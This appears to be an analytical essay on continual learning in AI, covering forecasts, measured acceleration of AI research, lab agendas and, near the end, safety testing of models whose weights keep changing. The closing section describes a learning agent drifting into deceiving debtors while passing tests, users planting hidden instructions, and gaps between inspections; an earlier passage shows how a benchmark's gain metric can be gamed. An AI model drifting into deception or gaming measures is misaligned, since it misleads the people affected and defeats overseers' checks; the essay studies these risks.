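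In the experiments described earlier, notes worked well for facts, less reliably for procedures, and worst for a faint pattern spread across many company reports. The claim that context and notes can't hold what a worker learns is therefore too strong, though it may be right about judgement that experts can't put into words. The main evidence for that exception comes from one small model, and none of the experiments lasted close to six months, so Patel's prediction about the video editor and Mowshowitz's bet both remain untested.

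### Whether the lessons have to reach the weights

Even if a worker must keep what it learns, it might not have to keep it in its weights. Patel thinks it should, partly because a cache that grows with every user would become unmanageable. He also says that people have no separate store that grows as they learn. That is only partly true, since the hippocampus seems to act as a separate store for recent experiences.

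His other reason is economic. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computation goes into serving users, and currently almost none of this improves the model. Yet a model encounters people's actual problems, and makes the mistakes that matter, when it is in use. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship. If copies of one model learned from millions of jobs and pooled what they learned, he thinks the result might be superintelligence without any new algorithm.

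This gives companies a strong reason to update the weights, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires updating them. Patel also expects the benefits of pooling to diminish. The first thousand copies working as consultants might each learn a lot, while the millionth might see almost nothing new.

Weights also have the practical disadvantage that changes to them don't transfer directly to a successor with a different design. Mowshowitz asks what would happen to a model's on-the-job learning if a new model replaced it every two months. Notes can transfer between models, and at the simulated bank, Mistral Large did better with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 than with its own.

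Forecasts of when models will learn as people do have differed by years. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, gave even odds by the end of 2028. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance continual learning would be solved within one or two years, and Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expects a weak early version, followed by another five to ten years of gradual improvement to reach human level, and doubts there will be a single breakthrough.

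### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach the same conclusion without comparing models to employees. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton argues that an agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and should keep adjusting its approximations to suit the part of the world it is in.

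Suppose cars take 40 metres to stop in summer and 60 in winter, and an agent can store only one number. The best fixed number is 50, which is wrong by 10 metres every day. An agent that stores yesterday's distance is wrong by 20 metres on two days a year and right on all the others. An agent that can store both distances and tell the season never has to learn again. So the case for continual learning depends on how much bigger the world is than the agent, and on whether the agent could have learned all the relevant variations in advance.

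Javed and Sutton don't think simulations can supply those variations. A simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, and it can't show an agent what its conversation partner is thinking. When the interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train their cars mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to find and fix the differences between the simulations and real roads. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

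In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically. They treat an agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment is always larger, however much the agent grows. They show that any agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible performance. This result depends heavily on their chosen goal, "interactivity", under which an agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much continuing to learn reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by construction. The result doesn't carry over to a goal such as keeping accurate accounts.

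The theorem also doesn't require changes to a network's weights. Lewandowski and colleagues define learning as an update to the agent's internal state, which for a language model could include its notes. Sutton is stricter, and when the interviewer suggested that chatbots learn by storing memories about their users, he objected that their weights never change. He also finds it implausible that a system that has stopped learning could have PhD-level expertise. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, which experts had missed, is strong evidence against that view, at least for fields with an extensive literature.

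A year earlier, Sutton had taken a broader view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in its context. Silver and Sutton argue that AI can't go far beyond human knowledge by imitating people, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that no one has made yet. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it. Human ratings also limit what AI can learn, because a rater may not recognise a better strategy. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn over months or years from measurable results in the world, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels.

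Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. This was training before release, like the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. The mathematical results of 2026 confirm that learning from experience can take AI beyond human data, but they don't show that this learning has to continue after release. The case for continued learning is stronger in subjects where the relevant evidence arrives slowly and only from the real world, as Silver and Sutton's example of climate research suggests.

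### A learner or a finished expert

Sutskever questions the usual picture of general intelligence as a system that can already do every job. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a human is not an AGI by that standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would begin a period of trial and error.

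Under this definition, general intelligence requires continual learning. Sutskever chose the definition because the only general intelligence we know works this way. But people may need to learn on the job partly because nobody can study every profession before starting work. A model can train on the literature of all of them, and Amodei thinks this breadth alone might eventually make models better than people at everything. Such a model would still need at least some way to learn a client's unwritten preferences.

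Hendrycks and colleagues also use people as their standard. They base their definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of research into human mental tests. They include storing long-term memories because these tests measure it, so they assume the need for continual learning rather than show it. They acknowledge that the abilities could reasonably be weighted differently and that the score does not directly predict how many jobs AI could automate.

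The definition also leaves room for argument about how a system may pass. In one test, the system must name a person it met yesterday, and in another it must format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An agent with good notes could do both. Hendrycks and colleagues think relying on search hides a weakness, and suggest an adapter that continually adjusts the weights. But if the notes worked every time, their objection would apply only to how the system remembers.

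They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. This claim does not depend on the definition. They expected long contexts to fail on tasks lasting days or weeks, but Claude's agents completed the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the help of a shared record. A formal proof suits this method unusually well, because each piece states exactly what it establishes and a computer can confirm it. A doctor who has followed a patient for years has no comparably exact and checkable record to pass on.

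## Whether automated AI research would supply what is missing

In the autumn of 2026, more people began to argue that general intelligence could arrive soon even if it requires continual learning. They think models may be able to do AI research well without learning on the job, and that large numbers of them could then invent the missing learning method. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explained why this argument changed his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

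In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel still held that current models lack basic learning abilities. He pointed out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

### Why AI research might suit current models

The argument has three premises. First, AI research has many measurable targets, such as the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Second, models now excel at well-defined problems with measurable results, as they did in mathematics during 2026. Third, a better learning method would improve these measurements.

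Patel thinks such models will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can produce powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. These abilities matter to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject as well as settle conjectures. An AI laboratory mainly wants a method that works, even if nobody can explain why, so it gains a lot from a system that keeps trying one idea after another.

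Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already saw attention as a way to carry information across long sequences. A system that had read all their work might have combined the pieces sooner. The pieces that mattered are easier to identify in hindsight, but researchers could at least test each combination by how well it translated text.

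Parts of continual learning are just as easy to test. A program can measure how much a model forgets after an update, or whether it can use a new fact to answer an indirect question. The experiments on self-distillation and sparse memory used small models, so a laboratory could try thousands of variations. But nobody has a quick test for the judgement that a worker builds up over months.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

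The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computation and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

Their main public measure is Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

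METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assists them and does little research entirely by itself.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

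Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the evidence could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

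### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training computation and software improvements that make the computation go further. The growth rates of the two add up. If software supplied a share s of the old growth, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires software to improve

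1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times if software supplied half the growth and 2.5 times if it supplied two thirds.

Researchers also need computation for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. In informal polls, staff put the figure at about twelvefold, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that speeding up researchers 3.5-fold would double overall progress, so it is very uncertain how much faster researchers must work to produce a given gain in progress.

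Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computation for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is labour and K is computation for research. If both triple, progress triples, but tripling labour alone would raise it only 1.8-fold. By this reasoning, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out, because experiments use a separate share of the company's chips. If Tadepalli is right, adding more AI researchers without more chips would speed up the search for a new learning method much less than METR's 80 per cent suggests.

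Patel's forecast also depends on progress accelerating well beyond what METR found. He imagines a year with as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. His December 2025 estimate of five to ten years for human-level continual learning would shrink to two and a half to five years at twice the old pace, and to 10 to 20 months at six times the old pace. Both calculations assume that work on continual learning speeds up as much as progress on well-defined tasks.

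AI's role in AI research appears to still be growing. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

### A different report from Google DeepMind

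Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human work. People were still needed to choose directions, design experiments and work out why a training run had gone wrong.

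DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and more computation.

These results don't clearly contradict METR's. An acceleration of 1.3 is at the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic, and the two companies may use AI differently. DeepMind's leaders have also sounded more optimistic than the report. One of them, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Newer models may have increased the acceleration since October,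 but the interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

### Finding the right measure

Patel's follow-up answers a post on X by Cindy Wu, who objects that someone has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and that the measure has to be hard to game. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building general intelligence.

An AI researcher could raise the normalised gain used by *Continual Learning Bench* without making an agent learn any more. The gain was 25 per cent for an agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it. If the researcher changed the agent so that it scored only 20 without experience but still 55 with it, the gain would rise to 44 per cent, even though the agent would be worse at the start and no better afterwards. Reporting both scores would expose this trick, but developers also have to anticipate other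 tricks.

Patel replies that good measures of general progress already exist. In pretraining, developers can test how well a model predicts unseen text. They could also time how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the tasks they were first tested on. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programming problems.

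Wu also says that good measures depend on data and practice environments. Patel accepts that data matters, and cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which required no expertise in other fields. The study covered pretraining, so it doesn't show that the same methods could produce the experience of a campaign manager or a doctor.

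Patel's reply is convincing for pretraining, but less so for continual learning. A model can get better at predicting unseen text without keeping anything it learns after release. How quickly a model learns unfamiliar games is a closer measure of continual learning, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are too short to test what a model retains over months.

### Whether a data centre can teach a model to learn

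Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would not quickly produce general superintelligence, because most skills take practice in the world. Programming is unusual because the web holds the code itself, while for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed says, for example, that Claude can write compellingly about strategy for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Making models learn more from each example wouldn't help with skills for which they have no examples.

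Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. A product's success depends on what customers choose, and some of their preferences may not exist until they see it. Automated researchers could therefore make a model better at every test in the data centre without making it better at business.

One answer is that the model could already know how to learn when it is deployed, and then learn each job by doing it. Reed replies that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to compare continual learning algorithms. Human learning evolved in response to such a set of problems.

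Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is more optimistic about what such training could achieve. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could outcompete people, and that superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

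Reed's argument is strongest for specific skills. A model can't know a customer's unspoken preferences before meeting the customer, however well it learns. But a general method of learning doesn't have to come from the job where a model later uses it. People who learn to investigate their mistakes at school can do the same at work. Whether simulated tasks are varied enough to teach a model such a method is an empirical question, and success on short games is only weak evidence that they are.

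Time is a further obstacle. To find out whether an agent improves over six months at a real job, a company has to wait six months. It can test a thousand designs at once, but if each round of designs depends on the results of the last, ten rounds take five years. Faster AI researchers can't shorten that wait without a quick test that predicts the six-month result, and developing one would take at least a few long trials.

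Other researchers also see learning from experience as a possible bottleneck. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of Zyphra described how superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. Models would excel at anything people put into a benchmark, but continual learning would remain unsolved and a gap between simulation and reality would persist. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said research gets held up wherever models are weakest, including where they can't check their own work well enough.

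Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how far automated research would accelerate itself. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects models' need for so much data to "melt away" as research accelerates, so that they learn quickly from all sorts of experience.

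Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027. If both forecasts are right, AI will pass Patel's test of mastering new games more than a decade before it can do every job.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its capabilities. Continual learning has problems of both kinds. Forgetting is easy to measure, so automated researchers could soon reduce it, but they could still struggle to teach models the judgement that a job requires.

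## How research agendas differ

A laboratory's answers to the two questions largely decide what it pays for. A laboratory that expects broad training, long reasoning and good notes to be enough will buy more practice tasks and chips, while one that thinks general intelligence depends on learning after release has to find a learning method that works at scale. The largest companies have mostly taken the first approach, and several well-known researchers have started laboratories to try the second. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product.

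### More practice before release

The large labs are mainly betting that training on a wide range of tasks with checkable results will let a model learn new jobs inside its context window, without changing its weights. According to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, supporters point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared once developers trained larger models.

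Besides adding environments and lengthening tasks, developers can train a model to manage its own context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes a method called Context-Folding. The agent opens a side branch for each subtask and keeps only a short summary once the subtask is done, which cuts the active context to about a tenth of its size. If that saving held for all kinds of work, a window of one million tokens could cover ten million tokens of work. An agent writing 1.2 million tokens a day would fill that window in a little over eight days, far short of six months.

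A reader of that essay suggested in reply that the shortage is in the training data. Long training texts are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A lab could collect or generate records of people and agents doing this and train models on them.

This agenda has produced far more than any other, including the mathematical proofs of 2026, longer time horizons and models that make better use of their notes. It is weakest on work that has no practice environment. If a developer kept every insurance task out of training and doubled the number of other environments, but the model got no better at insurance, that would count heavily against the bet. It would also count heavily against the bet if a gap between benchmark scores and everyday work, like the one in OpenAI's data, stayed just as wide as models improved.

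Among the large companies, Google has published the most detailed work on changing a model's weights, with Titans and Nested Learning. According to the *Overhang* essay, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of both papers, told an investor that they might be enough for continual learning, but doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude still rely on stored text.

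### Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026

Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Less than a month of the year is left, and whether the prediction has come true depends partly on what he meant by "satisfying".

If saving notes counts as continual learning, models have made progress. In a card game, Claude Fable 5 gained three times as much from saved files as an earlier model did. But no system on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard has gained much more than a quarter of the available points, and the leaderboard does not yet cover the newest models.

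If the learning must change the model's weights, the public evidence is against him. The *Overhang* essay found no leading model with this ability at the start of the year. Patel still treated it as a future development on 7 August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, and in late November he maintained that models lacked basic learning abilities.

Some companies now sell something close to it. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes Trajectory, whose platform records where a customer's AI falls short and uses these failures to improve it. One customer, Decagon, builds customer support agents. Trajectory starts from open models because its method requires access to the weights. Like Cursor's frequent updates to its Tab model, this uses experience to improve the weights, but only within one product, and engineers choose what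 counts as success. Nobody has shown a general model that learns an unfamiliar job this way. A laboratory may have an unannounced one, but on the public record Douglas's prediction has not come true.

### Oak Lab and learning from a stream

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed have made a sharper break with current methods. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that they left John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient". He told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake".

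Because of the big world hypothesis, Richard Sutton's Oak Lab wants agents that learn from each moment as it arrives. The lab's algorithms do not store or replay data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. This saves memory and computation, but replay is the simplest remedy for forgetting, so without it the learning rule itself has to protect what the agent already knows.

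The laboratory's first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes, deals with noise. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales from the temperature and last night's lottery numbers. When a forecast is wrong, ordinary training changes the weights on both, so the network keeps learning lottery patterns that don't exist. An algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size and learns that too. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets it out for a network that simply adds up its weighted inputs. After each example, with prediction error δ, the algorithm makes these changes for every input x_i and its weight w_i:

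β_i ← β_i + θ δ x_i h_i

α_i = exp(β_i)

w_i ← w_i + α_i δ x_i

h_i ← h_i [1 − α_i x_i²]⁺ + α_i δ x_i

Here α_i is the step size, θ sets how fast step sizes change, and h_i is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. If the latest error moves the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, those changes were too small, so the step size grows; if it moves the weight in the opposite direction, the step size shrinks.

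Suppose an input is always 1, its weight starts at zero, and θ and the first step size are both 0.1. The step size grows by 3.7 per cent on the second example if the right answer is 2 both times, but shrinks by 4.3 per cent if the answer switches from 2 to −2. Over thousands of examples, the weights on the lottery numbers would almost stop changing. Oak Lab's new version, NetworkIDBD, extends the idea to neural networks. In the laboratory's own tests, it learned the real pattern, while ordinary training fitted the noise.

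Continual backpropagation, which Sutton developed with Dohare and colleagues, replaces units that have stopped contributing. To find them, it scores each unit by a running average of

|output of the unit| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.3. If its output were 0.01, it would score 0.006 and be a candidate for replacement. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so the change does not disturb the network's answers. A grace period then protects the unit from replacement while it learns something useful. With 512 units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 steps.

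Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published experiments don't establish that, because they mainly tested whether networks could still learn new things. Replacing units could even cause forgetting. A unit that matters only on icy roads can seem useless in summer. If the running average keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step, the unit's score falls to less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of its original value after 1,000 steps without ice. Giving each weight its own step size seems more promising, because a weight with a tiny step size barely changes during later learning.

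### From single weights to plans

These algorithms are meant to support a larger design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. Sutton's abstract for NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists three main features. Every part of the system keeps learning, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent continually creates more abstract ways to describe its situation and its actions. MIT CSAIL gives the last of these as five steps, which a delivery robot can illustrate:

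1. The robot creates a new feature, such as whether its battery is full.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the subproblem, such as driving to the charger and waiting. Researchers call this an option.
4. It learns a model of the result, for example that charging takes 40 minutes and leaves it by the east wall.
5. It plans with the model, and may decide to charge before a long delivery instead of halfway through.

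The robot can then build further features out of earlier ones and plan in larger and larger units. Nobody has to tell it that batteries matter. Because there are an enormous number of possible features, OaK ranks them, creates subproblems only for the best, and keeps track of how useful everything has been.

OaK remains mostly a plan. According to galtay's notes on one of Sutton's talks, Sutton graded progress on each step. He judged that some steps would be finished if deep networks could learn continually and adjust their own learning. For others, he had many ideas but no specific proposal. This explains why Oak Lab began with step sizes, since the larger design can't work until the networks inside it learn reliably.

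Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. That is 20 picowatts per weight. If the agent used every weight ten times a second, it would have two picojoules for each use, but reading one byte from the memory of a current AI processor takes roughly 30 picojoules. Oak Lab would therefore need very different hardware or an agent that uses only a small fraction of its weights at any moment.

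The clearest evidence against Oak Lab's bet would be its methods losing their advantage in large networks, or an ordinary network with replay learning as much from the same stream at a similar cost. One of Sutton's supporting arguments already looks too strong. According to The Decoder, he argued in June that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK is a counterexample, since its agents judged each other's ideas. Much of the evaluation in the 2026 proofs came from outside checks, but scientists rely on those too.

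### David Silver's superlearner

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue a related idea. He has long believed that only reinforcement learning could take AI beyond human knowledge, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). The company is building what he calls a superlearner. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will discover everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining.

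Silver and Sutton both favor learning from experience but differ over where that experience should come from. According to a summary of an April 2026 interview in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver expects the next advance to come from action, trial and error, and simulated experience. Another investor's page, Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, refers to "engineering environments" as the source of new knowledge. Sutton and Javed want the experience to come from the real world instead.

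The best evidence for Silver's approach is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without training on human games. But the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner. AlphaProof, his later system for mathematics, started from human proofs, so it did not test whether a machine can learn without them.

Another difficulty is simulating "other minds", a phrase from the subtitle of rustj's essay. A simulated customer or patient has to behave like a real one, and the easiest way to build one is with a language model trained on human text. If Ineffable did this, it would be using human data after all. The company's public descriptions cover its aims and funding, so there are no results to assess yet. If its system did well at games and engineering but could not learn to work with people, or matched the abilities of language models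 only at far greater cost, that would suggest human text is a better starting point than Silver believes.

### Safe Superintelligence's undisclosed method

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The Decoder (2025) reports that he thinks the field has moved from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research". Models do well on hard tests but fail at basic tasks, and people learn from far less data. He suggests that human emotions may work as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a queen can tell that the last move was bad before the game ends. Such estimates could give a model feedback many times during a long attempt instead of once at the end.

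Sutskever has declined to explain his technical ideas, but SSI is now testing them with much more computation. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI, along with hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up. NVIDIA had seen some of it, so its investment is mild evidence in SSI's favour, though NVIDIA also gains a customer for its chips.

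In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of SSI's investors said the company would launch its first model within days. Outside experts believed this model could update its weights while reading a document. Globes also quoted a researcher who had tried an unnamed company's model and found that it knew everything he had written in 15 years. That model could have been searching an archive, so the anecdote does not show that it learned anything in its weights. Singh's October article put SSI's funding at about $8 billion and gave its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but mentioned no released model.

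Outsiders don't yet know what SSI has achieved. To demonstrate progress convincingly, SSI could give its model and an ordinary one the same few examples of an unfamiliar job and compare their performance weeks later. If SSI's model needed about as many examples as the ordinary one, SSI's main approach would have failed.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, begins with how to measure learning. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averages over many tasks, for a given level of skill

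efficiency ∝ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two players with the same prior knowledge master a new game equally well, one after 50 actions and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's score by giving it more practice.

In 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started a laboratory called Ndea to build a system that learns more efficiently. Their main method is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Given three grids in which every red square moves one place to the left, for instance, it might write a program that does this and run it on a fourth grid. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so Ndea uses a neural network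 to suggest which ones to try first.

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 per cent with an adapted harness seriously challenges the view that current methods cannot learn efficiently. The result is not decisive under Chollet's own definition, which judges efficiency relative to the knowledge and practice a model brings from training as well as its actions during the game. The test cannot measure that knowledge and practice. Chollet has also described the chain of thought in OpenAI's o3 as a search through programs written in ordinary language. On that view, reasoning models succeeded partly because they adopted his method. If they keep learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, Ndea will have to show what a separate system adds.

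### Safety research when the weights change

Much safety research assumes that people will use the same weights a company tests. According to Transformer, computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that a model that kept learning might invalidate all of those earlier tests.

If a model keeps learning, its weights tomorrow depend on its weights today and on whatever happens in between:

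w_{t+1} = w_t + U(w_t, e_t)

where e_t is the day's experience and U is the learning rule. Even if a day could bring only ten kinds of experience, a month would allow 10³⁰ different histories. Testers already sample only a tiny share of the possible prompts. They would now also have to sample the histories, and the *Overhang* essay argues that there is no clear point at which they could stop.

The same essay describes a subtler problem, which it calls ontology shift. Whether a model refuses an act it was trained to refuse depends on how it classifies the request. For example, an agent that refuses to deceive people might work for a debt collector. After months of letters that exaggerate the legal consequences of not paying, it may come to classify them as routine reminders. It would still refuse anything it recognised as deception, so a test that used the word "deception" might not reveal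 the problem.

Patel's August predictions warn of users planting hidden instructions. He knows of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates, a problem he compares to raising children. Parents can't supervise everything their children later learn, so they try to give them lasting values and common sense. A tester could let copies of a model learn from bad employers, manipulative users and false feedback, then measure how far each one drifted.

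Most published proposals replace testing at a single moment with testing throughout use. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for evaluating how a system changes as it learns. The *Overhang* essay predicts more monitoring while models run, limits on which parts of a model can change through learning, and investigations after failures. In a reply, the researcher Seth Herd suggests keeping new skills in an adapter that a company could remove, though he isn't sure how well that would work. Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections of companies instead of a check before release.

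If a company updated its model every day, a quarterly inspector would see about one version in 90. A harmful change that began at a random time would last an average of 45 days before the next visit, or 15 days if visits were monthly. Inspectors would therefore need automatic monitoring between visits. Neither Patel nor the *Overhang* essay sets a threshold for how much a model may change before someone has to test it again.

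Competition could also leave less time for testing. Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from use, those four months would give a rival's weaker model time to catch up. Customers would also have reasons to resist safety measures. Replacing a model that had learned their business, or going back to an earlier version after a failure, would be like dismissing an experienced employee.

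Continual learning would also produce more kinds of model to test. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all trained on similar data, and expects them to diverge as they learn from different work. He estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 sequences at once, so serving one person with a full set of personal weights might take over 100 times as much computation per answer as serving someone who shares weights with others. If adapters proved inadequate, large companies would be the first to have their own versions, and tests of the standard model would no longer cover those versions.

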